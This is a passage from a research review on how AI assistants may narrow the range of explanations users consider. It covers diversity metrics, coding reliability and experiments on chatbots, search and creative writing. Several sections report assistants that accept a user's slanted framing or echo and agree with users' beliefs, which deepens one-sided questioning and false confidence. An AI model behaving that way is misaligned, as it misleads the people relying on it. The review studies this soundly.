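where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders agree on 91% of answers. If each of them codes half the answers as containing one hypothesis and half as containing two, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.82. If each codes 90% of answers as containing one, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.50. This matters for frame narrowing, because people who have narrowed will mostly give short answers with one hypothesis.

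Coders tend to agree on easy judgements. Three experts reached a kappa of 0.84 when judging whether the final diagnoses in Kämmer and colleagues' experiment were correct, but that is probably easier than judging whether boredom and lost motivation are the same explanation. Coders should also agree on which hypotheses an answer contains, because two coders can count the same number but identify different hypotheses.

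Choi used an intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between participants' answers and how much comes from the coders. For the Perspective Diversity Index it was 0.817, but that figure describes the average of three coders. The reliability of one coder, *r*₁, follows from the reliability of the average of *k* coders, *r*ₖ:

*r*₁ = *r*ₖ / [*k* − (*k* − 1)*r*ₖ] = 0.817 / (3 − 2 × 0.817) ≈ 0.60.

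A study that used the same manual with only one coder would therefore get much noisier scores. The reliability figure also depends on how much participants differ. Scores varied far more in the group that had to use AI than in the others, which probably made overall reliability higher than it would be among people working alone.

A language model could code thousands of answers cheaply, but researchers would need to compare its coding with that of people who had coded a sample of the same answers. They should do this separately for each group and each stage of the study. Regular users may pick up the assistant's phrasing, for example, and a model might sort those phrases more easily than a person's own clumsy description of the same idea. Researchers should also keep the same model and instructions throughout, or recode everything at the end in random order. Otherwise, they could mistake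 a change in the model for a change in the participants.

The probe could be unreliable even with perfect coding, because a person may list different hypotheses on Tuesday and Thursday for no important reason. To measure test-retest reliability, researchers give people the probe twice, when little should have changed, and correlate the two sets of scores. A short gap lets people copy their first list from memory, while a long one gives them time to change their minds, so matched problems are useful here too. Choi tested each person only once, so the pilot provides no estimate of test-retest reliability.

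Low test-retest reliability makes it hard to tell whether one person has changed. If scores have a standard deviation of *s* and a test-retest correlation of *r*, the difference between two scores from someone who hasn't changed has a standard deviation of *s*√(2(1 − *r*)). In Kämmer and colleagues' experiment, the number of diagnoses that students listed without a checklist had a standard deviation of 1.7. If a probe for managers varied as much and had a correlation of 0.6, that difference would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 hypotheses. A fall from five hypotheses to four would then be almost no evidence that a particular manager had changed, although an average fall of one across several hundred managers would be easy to detect.

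## How can the diversity of hypotheses be put into a number?

Suppose the manager lists her own explanations in January and gives disengagement a probability of 0.30, overload 0.25, unclear goals 0.20, conflict 0.15 and illness 0.10. In March she names only three, with 0.80 on disengagement and 0.10 each on overload and unclear goals. Her thinking has clearly narrowed, but the size of the change depends on the measure. Most of the useful measures come from ecology, where biologists measure how diverse a forest is when some species are common and others rare. The same formulas work here if we treat each hypothesis as a species and its probability as that species' share of the forest.

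### From a count to an effective number

The number of hypotheses she considers falls from five to three. This count is easy to understand and doesn't depend on her stated probabilities, but it gives a hypothesis she barely believes the same weight as the one she thinks most likely.

Shannon entropy takes the probabilities into account:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is her belief in hypothesis *i*. It measures her uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and is zero when she puts all her belief on one. Hers falls from 1.54 to 0.64. These figures are hard to interpret, as Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, explains. With logarithms to base two, entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer when the questions are chosen as efficiently as possible. Sixteen equally likely hypotheses take four questions and eight take three, so someone who loses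 half of her hypotheses loses only a quarter of her entropy.

Jost's solution is to ask how many equally likely hypotheses would have the same entropy. The answer is the effective number of hypotheses:

*D* = exp(*H*).

The manager's effective number falls from 4.69 in January, almost as diverse as five equally likely hypotheses, to 1.89 in March, slightly less diverse than two. If she assigns some belief to "anything else", researchers should report that share separately, because treating it as one more hypothesis would be arbitrary.

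The count and the effective number belong to a family that the ecologist Mark Hill described in 1973:

*D*_q = (Σ *p*ᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

The order *q* sets how much the measure depends on common hypotheses and how much on rare ones. At order 0, the measure is the number of distinct hypotheses. The formula is undefined at order 1, but it approaches exp(*H*) as *q* approaches 1. At order 2, the measure is 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², and at infinite order it depends only on the most common hypothesis. Jost favours order 1 because it weights each item exactly by its frequency.

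All of these measures also have what Jost calls the doubling property. If a coder splits every hypothesis into two equal parts, such as "overloaded by old projects" and "overloaded by new ones", the effective number doubles. The coder's rules therefore partly determine whether the manager scores 4.69 or 9.37. Her percentage change is safer to report because it stays the same if the coder splits the January and March hypotheses the same way.

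A single number also can't show how a person's belief is divided among hypotheses. Someone with two hypotheses at 66% and 34% has an effective number of 1.90, almost the same as the manager's in March, but takes the rival explanation much more seriously than the manager takes either of hers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore interpret the effective number together with the share of the most common item. They asked 15 language models for 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23. Some responses listed several metaphors, however, and among the 617 that committed to one, the effective number was only 1.86. For people who mention many explanations but believe only one, the effective number would similarly depend on whether we count the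 explanations they mention or only those they believe.

### How much narrowing does the evidence justify?

Suppose the manager learns in February that her team member turned down an interesting new project. He would be three times as likely to do this if he were disengaged as under any of the other four explanations. To update her beliefs using Bayes' rule, she multiplies her belief in disengagement by three, which gives 0.90, leaves the others as they are, and divides all five by their new total of 1.60. Disengagement rises to 0.56, and the others fall to 0.16, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.06.

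The effective number of this set is 3.56. The evidence therefore justifies a fall of about 1.1 from her starting point of 4.69. Her effective number fell by 2.8, so about 1.7 of that is excess narrowing. This is the gap *B*\* − *B* that was measured earlier with a simple count, but it now also accounts for how evenly her belief is spread across the hypotheses.

| Order | January | Justified by the evidence | March | Excess narrowing |
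|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (count) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 1 (exponential of entropy) | 4.69 | 3.56 | 1.89 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4.44 | 2.71 | 1.52 | 1.2 |
| Infinite (leading hypothesis only) | 3.33 | 1.78 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

This evidence makes four hypotheses less likely but rules none of them out, so the justified count stays at five. A count would therefore treat both hypotheses she dropped as excess losses, even if the evidence had made them very unlikely.

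She might have gone wrong by counting the evidence twice, which would have raised her belief in disengagement to 0.79, close to her actual 0.80, and made her effective number 2.19. Most of the excess could come from this double-counting, and the rest would come from dropping conflict and illness. She could double-count by taking the assistant's reply as separate confirmation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a similar error mathematically. In the model, an AI system learns its users' beliefs and repeats them, and each user mistakes the result for independent information. When trust between the users and the system is high enough, they become confident in something false.

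The weak point of the benchmark is the figure of three, because nobody knows exactly how likely a disengaged employee is to refuse a project. Researchers could ask several experts who don't know what the manager concluded, and report the range of their estimates. If their estimates ran from two to five, the justified effective number would run from 4.09 to 2.86, and the excess from 2.2 to 1.0. The manager would have narrowed too much on any of these estimates, but the excess would vary by a factor of about two.

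Researchers can set a firmer benchmark with invented cases because they decide what the evidence shows. The simplest option is to give people facts that favour no hypothesis, as Kourtidis and colleagues did with physicians. The justified effective number of hypotheses is then the one each person started with, so any fall is more narrowing than the evidence supports. However, an invented case can't include the months of conversation that make the manager's own problem interesting.

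Good evidence can also justify a broader set of hypotheses. If the manager had learned something three times as likely under illness, her least likely hypothesis, her effective number should have risen from 4.69 to 4.85. If it had stayed the same, her set would have been narrower than the evidence warranted, but a researcher looking only for a fall would have missed this.

### Explanations that are nearly the same

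The effective number treats any two hypotheses as completely different. *Measuring diversity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) objects to the same assumption in ecology, where the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. The manager might list "he is bored", "he has lost his motivation", "he has too much to do" and "he is on too many projects". Coders would probably merge these four into two hypotheses. They would find it harder to decide whether "he is bored" and "he is angry about his missed promotion" both count as disengagement or are two separate explanations.

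Leinster and Cobbold replace that yes-or-no decision with a similarity *Z*ᵢⱼ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical) for each pair. At order 2, their measure is

*D* = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ *Z*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ,

where the sum covers every pair, including each hypothesis with itself. The sum is the similarity one would expect between two hypotheses drawn at random according to her beliefs, so the diversity is high when two such draws usually have little in common.

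Suppose the four statements are equally likely, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. For each statement, the expected similarity to a random draw is 0.25 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.475. The diversity is 1/0.475, or about 2.1, whereas the ordinary effective number is 4. If the similarity within each pair were 0.5, the diversity would be about 2.7. The result therefore depends on who sets the similarities and how.

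*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduces a related measure, developed for machine learning. It starts from a table of the similarities between *n* items, divides every entry by *n*, and calculates the table's eigenvalues, which describe how much of the variation lies in each independent direction. The eigenvalues add up to one, so they can replace the probabilities in the entropy formula. The score is the exponential of that entropy. For the four statements, the eigenvalues are 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, which give a score of 2.4. The basic version gives every item the same weight, but Friedman and Dieng also define one that weights the items by their probabilities. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to Hill's other orders.

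The similarities should reflect what the explanations claim, not how they are worded. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares hypotheses by their predictions. Judges could do the same with the manager's list by asking what each explanation predicts about three checks: whether the team member would recover if he had fewer projects, whether he still does well on tasks he enjoys, and whether he avoids one colleague. If two explanations agree on two checks and disagree on the third, they make four distinct predictions between them and share two, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The manager could then look into the third check, because the result would help her choose between the two explanations. *GEAR* used puzzles whose hypotheses were computer programs, so running the programs gave their predictions. For the manager's list, people would have to judge what an explanation such as boredom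 predicts, and the similarity would depend on which checks they chose.

### What distances between texts leave out

Researchers with thousands of answers often skip the coding and compare the texts automatically. Software turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. The usual distance between two texts, given for example in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Averaged over all pairs of *n* texts, it is

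*d* = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ [1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)],

where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of text *i* and the sum covers each pair once.

This average can stay the same or rise when a person considers fewer hypotheses. If five explanations are all equally far apart, the manager could forget any three and the mean distance between the explanations would not change. If instead the three she forgot lay between the other two, the mean would go up.

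Embeddings also respond to wording. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* gives two examples from a task about fitness products. Two people suggested eating more fruit in different words, and their ideas had a cosine similarity of 0.37. A language model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which are different products, but their similarity was 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. With these similarities, the Vendi score would be 1.86 for the two fruit ideas and 1.51 for the two products. The near-duplicates would count as more diverse, and a better formula couldn't correct this because the error is in the similarities.

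This is a serious problem for studying people who pick up an assistant's phrasing. If the manager described five explanations in her own varied words in January and the same five in the assistant's uniform phrases in March, embeddings would show narrowing. In the fitness study, the groups ranked in the same order with embeddings as with categories, but the standardised difference in diversity between humans and the default model was two to three times as large with embeddings.

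Answers to the same question also resemble each other just because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt typically had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, compared with 0.11 for responses to different prompts. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, a threshold earlier research had used as a sign of convergence.

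The error can also go in the other direction. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of embedding spread rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The comparison isn't clean, because more of the poetic responses were too unclear to classify. Still, it shows that a large change in embeddings is weak evidence that anyone has thought of new explanations.

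### Which hypotheses survive?

The breadth of a person's hypotheses can stay the same while the hypotheses themselves change. Suppose in March the manager had replaced conflict and illness with bad software and a long commute, and had given her five hypotheses the same five probabilities as in January. Her count and effective number would be unchanged, although she would no longer be considering that he might be ill and need a doctor.

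Survival is the share of her original hypotheses that remain:

*S* = (number of January hypotheses still present in March) / (number in January).

She kept 3 of her 5 January hypotheses, or 60%, and adding new ones doesn't change that share. Researchers can also weight each hypothesis by how strongly she believed it in January. The three she kept accounted for 75% of her belief, so she mostly lost explanations that she had thought less likely. To count additions as well, researchers can use the Jaccard index, which Jost derives from the same family of effective numbers. It divides the number of hypotheses that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. With the two replacements, that is 3/7, or 43%.

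People sometimes forget to write down hypotheses they are still considering, so survival is rarely 100% even if their thinking hasn't changed. If they list each of these hypotheses only 80% of the time, average survival will be 80% among people whose thinking is the same. A survival rate therefore means little without a comparison, such as survival over a few days or among people who didn't use the assistant.

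Survival also doesn't show why a hypothesis disappeared. *SHELDON* (Joshi, Shethia and Lam, 2026) describes an AI system for diagnosis that marks each hypothesis as retained or set aside, and can return to one it set aside after three rounds. Researchers could code the manager's hypotheses in a similar way, adding a third label for the most worrying group, those she no longer mentions and can't give a reason for rejecting.

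### Length, floors and far-fetched ideas

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that comparisons of diversity are unreliable unless they account for text length. Counts of explanations tend to favour long answers, which have more room to mention them. According to *Diverse, not Short* (2025), most diversity measures favour short texts, although at least one automatic measure of meaning favours long ones. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives two reasons for the bias towards short texts: longer texts reuse more words, and representing a long text as one embedding can blur its separate ideas.

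If the manager is tired of the study by March and writes less, she may therefore appear narrower or broader depending on the measure. *Diverse, not Short* compares each text with others of the same length. When people give different numbers of answers, researchers can use rarefaction, a method from ecology that *More Is Not More* (2026) applies to opinions. They repeatedly draw random samples of the same size from each group and compare them. Either correction could remove part of a real effect, because someone who considers fewer explanations has less to write.

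Short lists can also hide narrowing, because a person who starts with one hypothesis can't go any lower on either the count or the effective number. The experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues had this limitation. If half of the participants start at the minimum and the other half lose one hypothesis each, the average loss will be only 0.5. Researchers can choose problems with several common causes and report how many people started at the minimum.

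At the other extreme, a broad set may consist mostly of poor explanations. If the manager adds a family curse and industrial espionage to her list, her count rises by two. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi score alongside a separate measure of quality, and *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds quality into the score. Separate figures are better for measuring frame narrowing, because a combined score can't show whether a person has fewer ideas or worse ones.

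Before measuring diversity, He and colleagues removed hypotheses that contradicted the observations. This made a large difference for open language models with about 70 billion parameters, since only about 20% of their hypotheses were consistent with what they had been shown. Experts could likewise remove explanations that contradict the manager's own facts. They should not remove everything except the true cause, because He and colleagues found that benchmarks with a single accepted answer mark about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong.

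### Testing the measures

Before using a measure on people, researchers can test it on answers they have changed in known ways. They might take a few hundred real lists of hypotheses and delete two from each, or replace two with rewordings of a third. A measure of breadth should fall in both cases. It should stay the same if they reword every hypothesis or add irrelevant detail. If they replace two hypotheses with new ones, survival should fall but breadth should not.

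Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on 21 measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sequences of five datasets with 10,000 items each, varying only the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. Then they checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order. Six measures were nearly perfect on simulated data, but none met the same standard on sentences from Wikipedia. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice, did about half as well on real text as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

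Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network, performed best overall. On real text, its average correlation with the correct order was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. These results may not carry over to the manager, who has five hypotheses rather than 10,000 sentences. The tests also checked only whether each measure put the datasets in the right order, and a measure can do that while exaggerating the differences, as embeddings did in the fitness study.

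Researchers can test whether a measure responds to meaning or wording by using examples in which the two conflict. *StructSim* (2026) uses groups of three ideas, in which the first may share its core mechanism with the second and its surface wording with the third. For the manager, the three might be "this project bores him", "he no longer cares about the work" and "this project exhausts him". A good measure should place the first two closer together than the first and third. *More Is Not More* also checks for false alarms by comparing two conditions already known to be about equally diverse.

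Tests with planted changes show only that a measure detects what its designers had in mind, so researchers also need to compare it with human judgement. Experts can group real explanations by meaning, without knowing who wrote them or when. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), five experts judged which of two sets of ideas was more diverse, and the Vendi score agreed with them in 87% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Two mean-based alternatives did almost as well, at 81% and 82%. These results are encouraging for comparing large sets of ideas, but the sets came from language models, whose wording is more uniform than people's.

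Judging individual pairs is harder. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a classifier, trained on human-written responses, that decides whether two answers are really different. Given one matching pair and one different pair, it ranks them correctly 81% of the time. Five hypotheses make ten pairs, so a few errors could change a person's score substantially. Human coding is still better for a study of a few hundred people with short lists.

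### Which measures to use

No single measure covers every way in which the manager's thinking could change, but a small set can cover most of them.

| Measure | What it guards against | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct hypotheses, coded by people who don't know the group or date | Errors in people's stated probabilities | Belief concentrated on one hypothesis |
| Effective number at order 1, with the leading hypothesis's share | A long list that hides near-certainty | Near-duplicates and replacements |
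| Similarity-sensitive diversity at order 2, with similarities rated by people | Counting variations of one explanation as alternatives | Mistakes in the ratings |
| Survival of the original hypotheses | Replacements that leave breadth unchanged | Whether the person had a reason to drop one |
| Excess narrowing against the evidence benchmark | Mistaking good reasoning for harm | Evidence the person never looked for |
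| Share of hypotheses that experts find plausible | Breadth made up of far-fetched ideas | Unusual explanations that are true |

Researchers should choose one of these as the main outcome before they collect data. If they tested six unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, they would have a 26% chance of at least one false positive. These six overlap, so the real risk is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Excess narrowing in the effective number best fits the definition of frame narrowing, provided the experts roughly agree on what the evidence shows. If they don't, the plain effective number is a better choice, used with a comparison group that received the same facts without the assistant.

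## Do assistants offer a narrow or a wide range of interpretations?

Researchers can measure an assistant's replies the same way they measure a person's list of hypotheses. If the assistant mentions only disengagement every Monday, the manager may consider fewer explanations, but she might also think of ones it left out. If it mentions all five, she might still ignore most of them. Evidence about replies therefore concerns a possible cause of frame narrowing, not the narrowing itself.

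### Chatbots compared with web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of this kind. The researchers asked 27 language models about 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic. A language model then split the 1.7 million replies into about 70 million claims, and software grouped claims that implied each other, so that two wordings of the same claim counted once. For each topic, the researchers calculated the effective number of claims with the same formula used to calculate the manager's 4.69 effective hypotheses in January.

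Samples of equal size make a source with many rare claims look less diverse than it is, because they miss more of its claims. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues estimated how completely each sample covered its source, then trimmed the fuller samples until all the models had equal coverage. For comparison, they took up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. These web pages often had lower coverage than any model's sample, which trimming can't fix, so the diversity figure for search is probably too low.

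| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, answering from memory | 940 |
| Average model, given passages from web search | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Google results | 3,110 |

Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reversed the comparison and described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7%. The average model had less than a third of the diversity of search when it answered from memory, and about half when it could draw on web passages.

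More encouragingly, diversity rose with successive releases between late 2022 and 2025 in three of the four model families, all but Qwen. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 made the largest gains in a single generation. But larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same standard material. The newest models tested are now more than a year old, so the study can't show whether current ones have caught up with search.

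These figures describe what many people would see between them, since few people would send 200 prompts about one topic or read 40 web pages on it. Suppose 100 managers each ask why a team member's work is slipping. If the assistant gives each manager one of five explanations, and each explanation goes to 20 managers, the effective number across all the replies is five, although each manager has seen only one. If every manager gets all five, the effective number is also five. The pooled score is the same in both cases, but only the second case helps an individual manager consider more than one explanation.

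The score also counts claims rather than hypotheses, so "The wall fell in 1989" adds to it without explaining anything, and false claims count as much as true ones. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) use a definition closer to the manager's problem, the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model shows its users. In the two domains they tested, leading models often gave the same few standard answers although many others were valid. That makes it more plausible that an assistant would keep returning to an obvious explanation such as disengagement. However, nobody could list every valid explanation for a colleague's behaviour, so the test would be hard to repeat on the manager's question.

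### How the question narrows the answer

An assistant that could offer many explanations may still give the manager only one because of how she asks. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments on this with 9,906 participants. It proposes that people's beliefs slant their search terms, that search tools return what best matches those terms, and that the results leave people's beliefs mostly unchanged.

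To test whether beliefs affect wording, they asked 768 people for their views on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction. The slant correlated weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 in another experiment, in which 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding them hardly changed the result. The manager could therefore slant her question even if she sincerely wants to know the answer.

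To test whether wording affects beliefs, the researchers randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. In a further check, 251 people saw the same balanced results whichever phrase they had been given, and their beliefs did not differ by phrase. This suggests that the search results, not the phrases themselves, changed people's minds.

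The effect also appeared with an early version of ChatGPT. After 774 people each read its answer to one of two opposite questions, the two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, but Urminsky said in the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026) that they typically gave several detailed paragraphs on the side the user had asked about and a short caveat at the end, which was not enough to prevent this effect. Scoring replies by counting hypotheses could miss this imbalance. Three paragraphs on an employee's disengagement and a closing remark that he might be overloaded would count as two hypotheses, but the manager might take in only one.

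Because these experiments assigned people at random, they show that slanted results changed what individuals believed. They probably overstate the effect of a typical question, because they compare people pushed in opposite directions, while most people's own search terms were neutral. They also recorded only each person's position on a single scale. None of the experiments tested the effect of repeating a slanted question many times, as a manager would by asking "why has he stopped caring?" every Monday.

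Leung and Urminsky found that prompting users to correct for their own narrow searches had limited success. Changing the search engine or chatbot to give broader results worked better, and according to Scientific American, participants found those results just as useful and relevant as the standard ones. Microsoft's Bing sometimes reworded a slanted query, such as one about why nuclear energy is dangerous, into a question about risks and benefits. The narrow search effect disappeared on topics where it did this. An assistant could likewise treat "why has he stopped caring?" as "why is his work slipping?"

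In an earlier pair of experiments, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether people slant their questions more in conversation than in a search box. For *Generative Echo Chamber?*, they had 115 people research a controversial policy, such as cancelling student debt, with either a web search or a chatbot that ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4. Both tools drew on the same balanced set of articles. For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that went against the person's existing view from the percentage that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15.0 with the chatbot, and 16.2 with a version of the chatbot that cited its sources. People made only three or four queries each, so the gap between the chatbot and web search amounts to roughly half a query per person.

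The extra slant did not visibly change people's attitudes or the essays they wrote, which were about equally one-sided with either tool, perhaps because the chatbot gave balanced answers even to slanted questions. But when people later read two new articles, chatbot users preferred the one that agreed with them by a wider margin.

The slant was much larger when the chatbot shared the user's view. In the second experiment, the score was 42.9% with an agreeing chatbot, 15.6% with a neutral one and 12.3% with an opposing one. The difference between the last two was not significant. The researchers reused the neutral group from their first experiment, so they did not assign people to all three chatbots at random, but the gap between the agreeing and neutral chatbots is large. It suggests that agreement affects the user's next question as well as their current belief, which would strengthen the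 feedback loop in the sycophancy models.

### Different people, similar stories

The best-known evidence that AI narrows ideas comes from Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Compared with stories written alone, independent readers rated stories as 5.4% more novel when the writer had access to one AI idea and 8.1% more novel when the writer had access to five. But the stories by people with access to AI ideas were also more similar to each other, as measured by software that compared the texts.

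Reports of that second result often overstate it. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five, on a scale from 0 to 100 where stories written without AI already averaged about 90. Doshi and Hauser expressed these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among stories written without AI, but the scores themselves rose by only about 1%. The 1% figure may understate the change, because this kind of score is high even for texts with different ideas.

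Everyone who asked for help on the same topic got ideas from the same prompt, which may explain much of the convergence. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, tested this by having a model write 300 plots as ten characters, one of them a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots the researchers generated with one of the original study's prompts. They then had people write stories with no plot from the model, one plot or up to five, and analysed 97 of the stories.

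The loss of diversity did not reappear. By the original study's measure, stories were slightly less alike with one plot (by 0.49 points) or five (by 0.36), though neither difference was significant. The sample was small, and Wan and Kalman put their chance of detecting effects of the size they observed at only 55%. Still, judging by their standard errors, any increase in similarity was probably below about 0.5 points with one plot and 0.6 with five, less than Doshi and Hauser found. A bigger weakness is that no group in the new experiment received uniform plots, so the comparison depends on an earlier study with other writers and an older model. The characters may therefore not be the only reason for the difference.

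Even if varied characters prevent homogenisation across users, they may not widen the range of ideas each person considers. A writer who receives one unusual plot still has only one plot, just as each of the managers hears only one explanation.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 333 people contributed to 427 stories that passed through planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Stories produced entirely by AI were more creative but less diverse than those produced entirely by people. When one person did the planning and AI did everything else, diversity rose and stayed higher through the later stages, with no loss of creativity. A person who only wrote the draft or reviewed it made much less difference.

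Li and colleagues also found that AI tended to keep and elaborate what it received, while people more often removed or transformed it. That helps explain why a human plan survived. This tendency benefits a group because it keeps each person's starting idea distinct. It could be bad for the manager, though, because she would end up with a more detailed version of her first hunch.

### The case that assistants widen thinking

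There are good reasons to expect an assistant to broaden a person's thinking. Its training data covers far more workplaces than the manager has seen, it can keep offering explanations for as long as the manager asks, and it can mention illness, which a person might be embarrassed to raise. In Anderson and colleagues' study, participants covered more categories of ideas with ChatGPT than with a deck of cards, and in Choi's pilot, people who had to use AI mentioned more perspectives. The narrowing found in other experiments may also come from a poor way of using AI, in which a person receives a finished answer and has little reason to improve on it.

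Maier and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. All participants who used the question-asking model started with an idea of their own. The model supplied background knowledge and analogies from other fields to help them explore alternatives. Once they chose one, it asked questions that led them to develop it. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more diverse their ideas were than those of people who used other versions of the model.

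| Compared with a model that | Uses for car sensors (486 people) | Product ideas (640 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the idea once | +0.76 | +0.39 |
| Rewrote it in several steps | not tested | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Chatted with no special instructions | 0.00 | −0.48 |

Users of an ordinary chatbot had ideas just as diverse as those of the question-asking model's users in the first experiment, and more diverse in the second. But the chatbot users' ideas were no better than those of people without AI, and Maier and colleagues suspect that some of the variety in the first experiment came from ideas that ignored the task's constraints. The question-asking model's advantage is that it improved both diversity and quality.

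Maier and colleagues also compared each person's idea before and after using the model. Ideas moved away from the group's average starting idea when the model asked questions (by 0.07) and toward it when the model rewrote them (by 0.09). This comparison follows individuals, but it measures how unusual one idea became, not how many ideas a person had in mind. The ideas also grew longer as people developed them, which can change such scores.

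People who answered the model's questions rated their mental workload at 60 out of 100, compared with 41 for those whose ideas the model rewrote. In a sample of 20 conversations, 90% of people in the rewriting group accepted the new version without developing it further. The manager might therefore prefer the assistant that does less to broaden her thinking, especially when she is busy.

The diversity of what people write with an assistant can also depend on their incentives. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write short stories and 400 write sales pitches for a camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked. The researchers offered some participants a bonus for originality and others one for technical quality. Among people who used AI to write pitches, those offered the originality bonus produced more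 diverse texts on six of seven measures. The differences for stories were mostly in the same direction but were not significant, possibly because the sample was smaller.

The records of how people worked suggest that this is because users put back much of the variety themselves. The AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to each other than the texts people finally submitted. People rewarded for originality kept less of the AI's wording, though they still consulted it. Their editing seems to have mattered more than their prompts, because in the story task they spent up to 50% longer writing prompts without a matching gain in diversity.

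Incentives did not remove the effect of AI entirely. In 19 of 28 comparisons, texts written with AI were still significantly more alike than texts written without it. People with more experience of AI also tended to keep more of its text. That is a worrying sign for someone who consults an assistant every week, but this finding compares different people, and those who are happy to accept AI text may use AI more. The bonus also rewarded people for being different from others, whereas a manager wants the right explanation. Nobody in these experiments earned more for considering several explanations before choosing one.

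### Which features matter

An assistant's tendency to accept the user's framing is probably the most important feature for the manager. The narrow search experiments show its effect on individuals, and also that a tool can counteract it by widening the question before answering. Access to varied sources should also help, but the evidence for that comes from pooled replies, and a model can read 20 web pages and still give her one conclusion.

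The room each explanation gets and who has to produce it also matter. An assistant could ask the manager for her own explanations first, add those she had missed, and suggest a way to check each one, such as looking at his task list for signs of overload. Another assistant built on the same model could take her first sentence as settled and write four polished paragraphs about motivation. The experiments give reason to expect that the first design would leave her with more hypotheses. This is still a prediction, because the studies of stories, pitches and product ideas mostly measured differences between people, and the search experiments measured beliefs and queries.

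The manager may also never notice what a single reply leaves out. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) presents a tool that asks a model the same question 12 times, maps the replies so that the user can see which are typical, and then generates text further from them. In computer tests, this raised the diversity of the output by 85% to 167%, though only 16 people have tried the tool. A simpler version might be enough for the manager. If she could see that 11 of 12 replies gave disengagement as the explanation, she would know that getting the same answer next Monday reflected the assistant's tendencies more than her team member's behavior.

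## Do the effects of persuasion build up or fade over weeks?

The manager reads every Monday from January to March that her team member is disengaged. She could be much more certain of it by spring if each session strengthens her belief a little and the effect lasts, but if the effect wears off by Thursday, she may be about as certain after twelve sessions as after one. Researchers who study news and political persuasion have followed people long enough to compare these possibilities. Most of the effect of a single message fades within weeks, while repetition can make the effect larger and help it last. However, they measured people's opinions, not the range of explanations people considered.

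### Reading the same slant again

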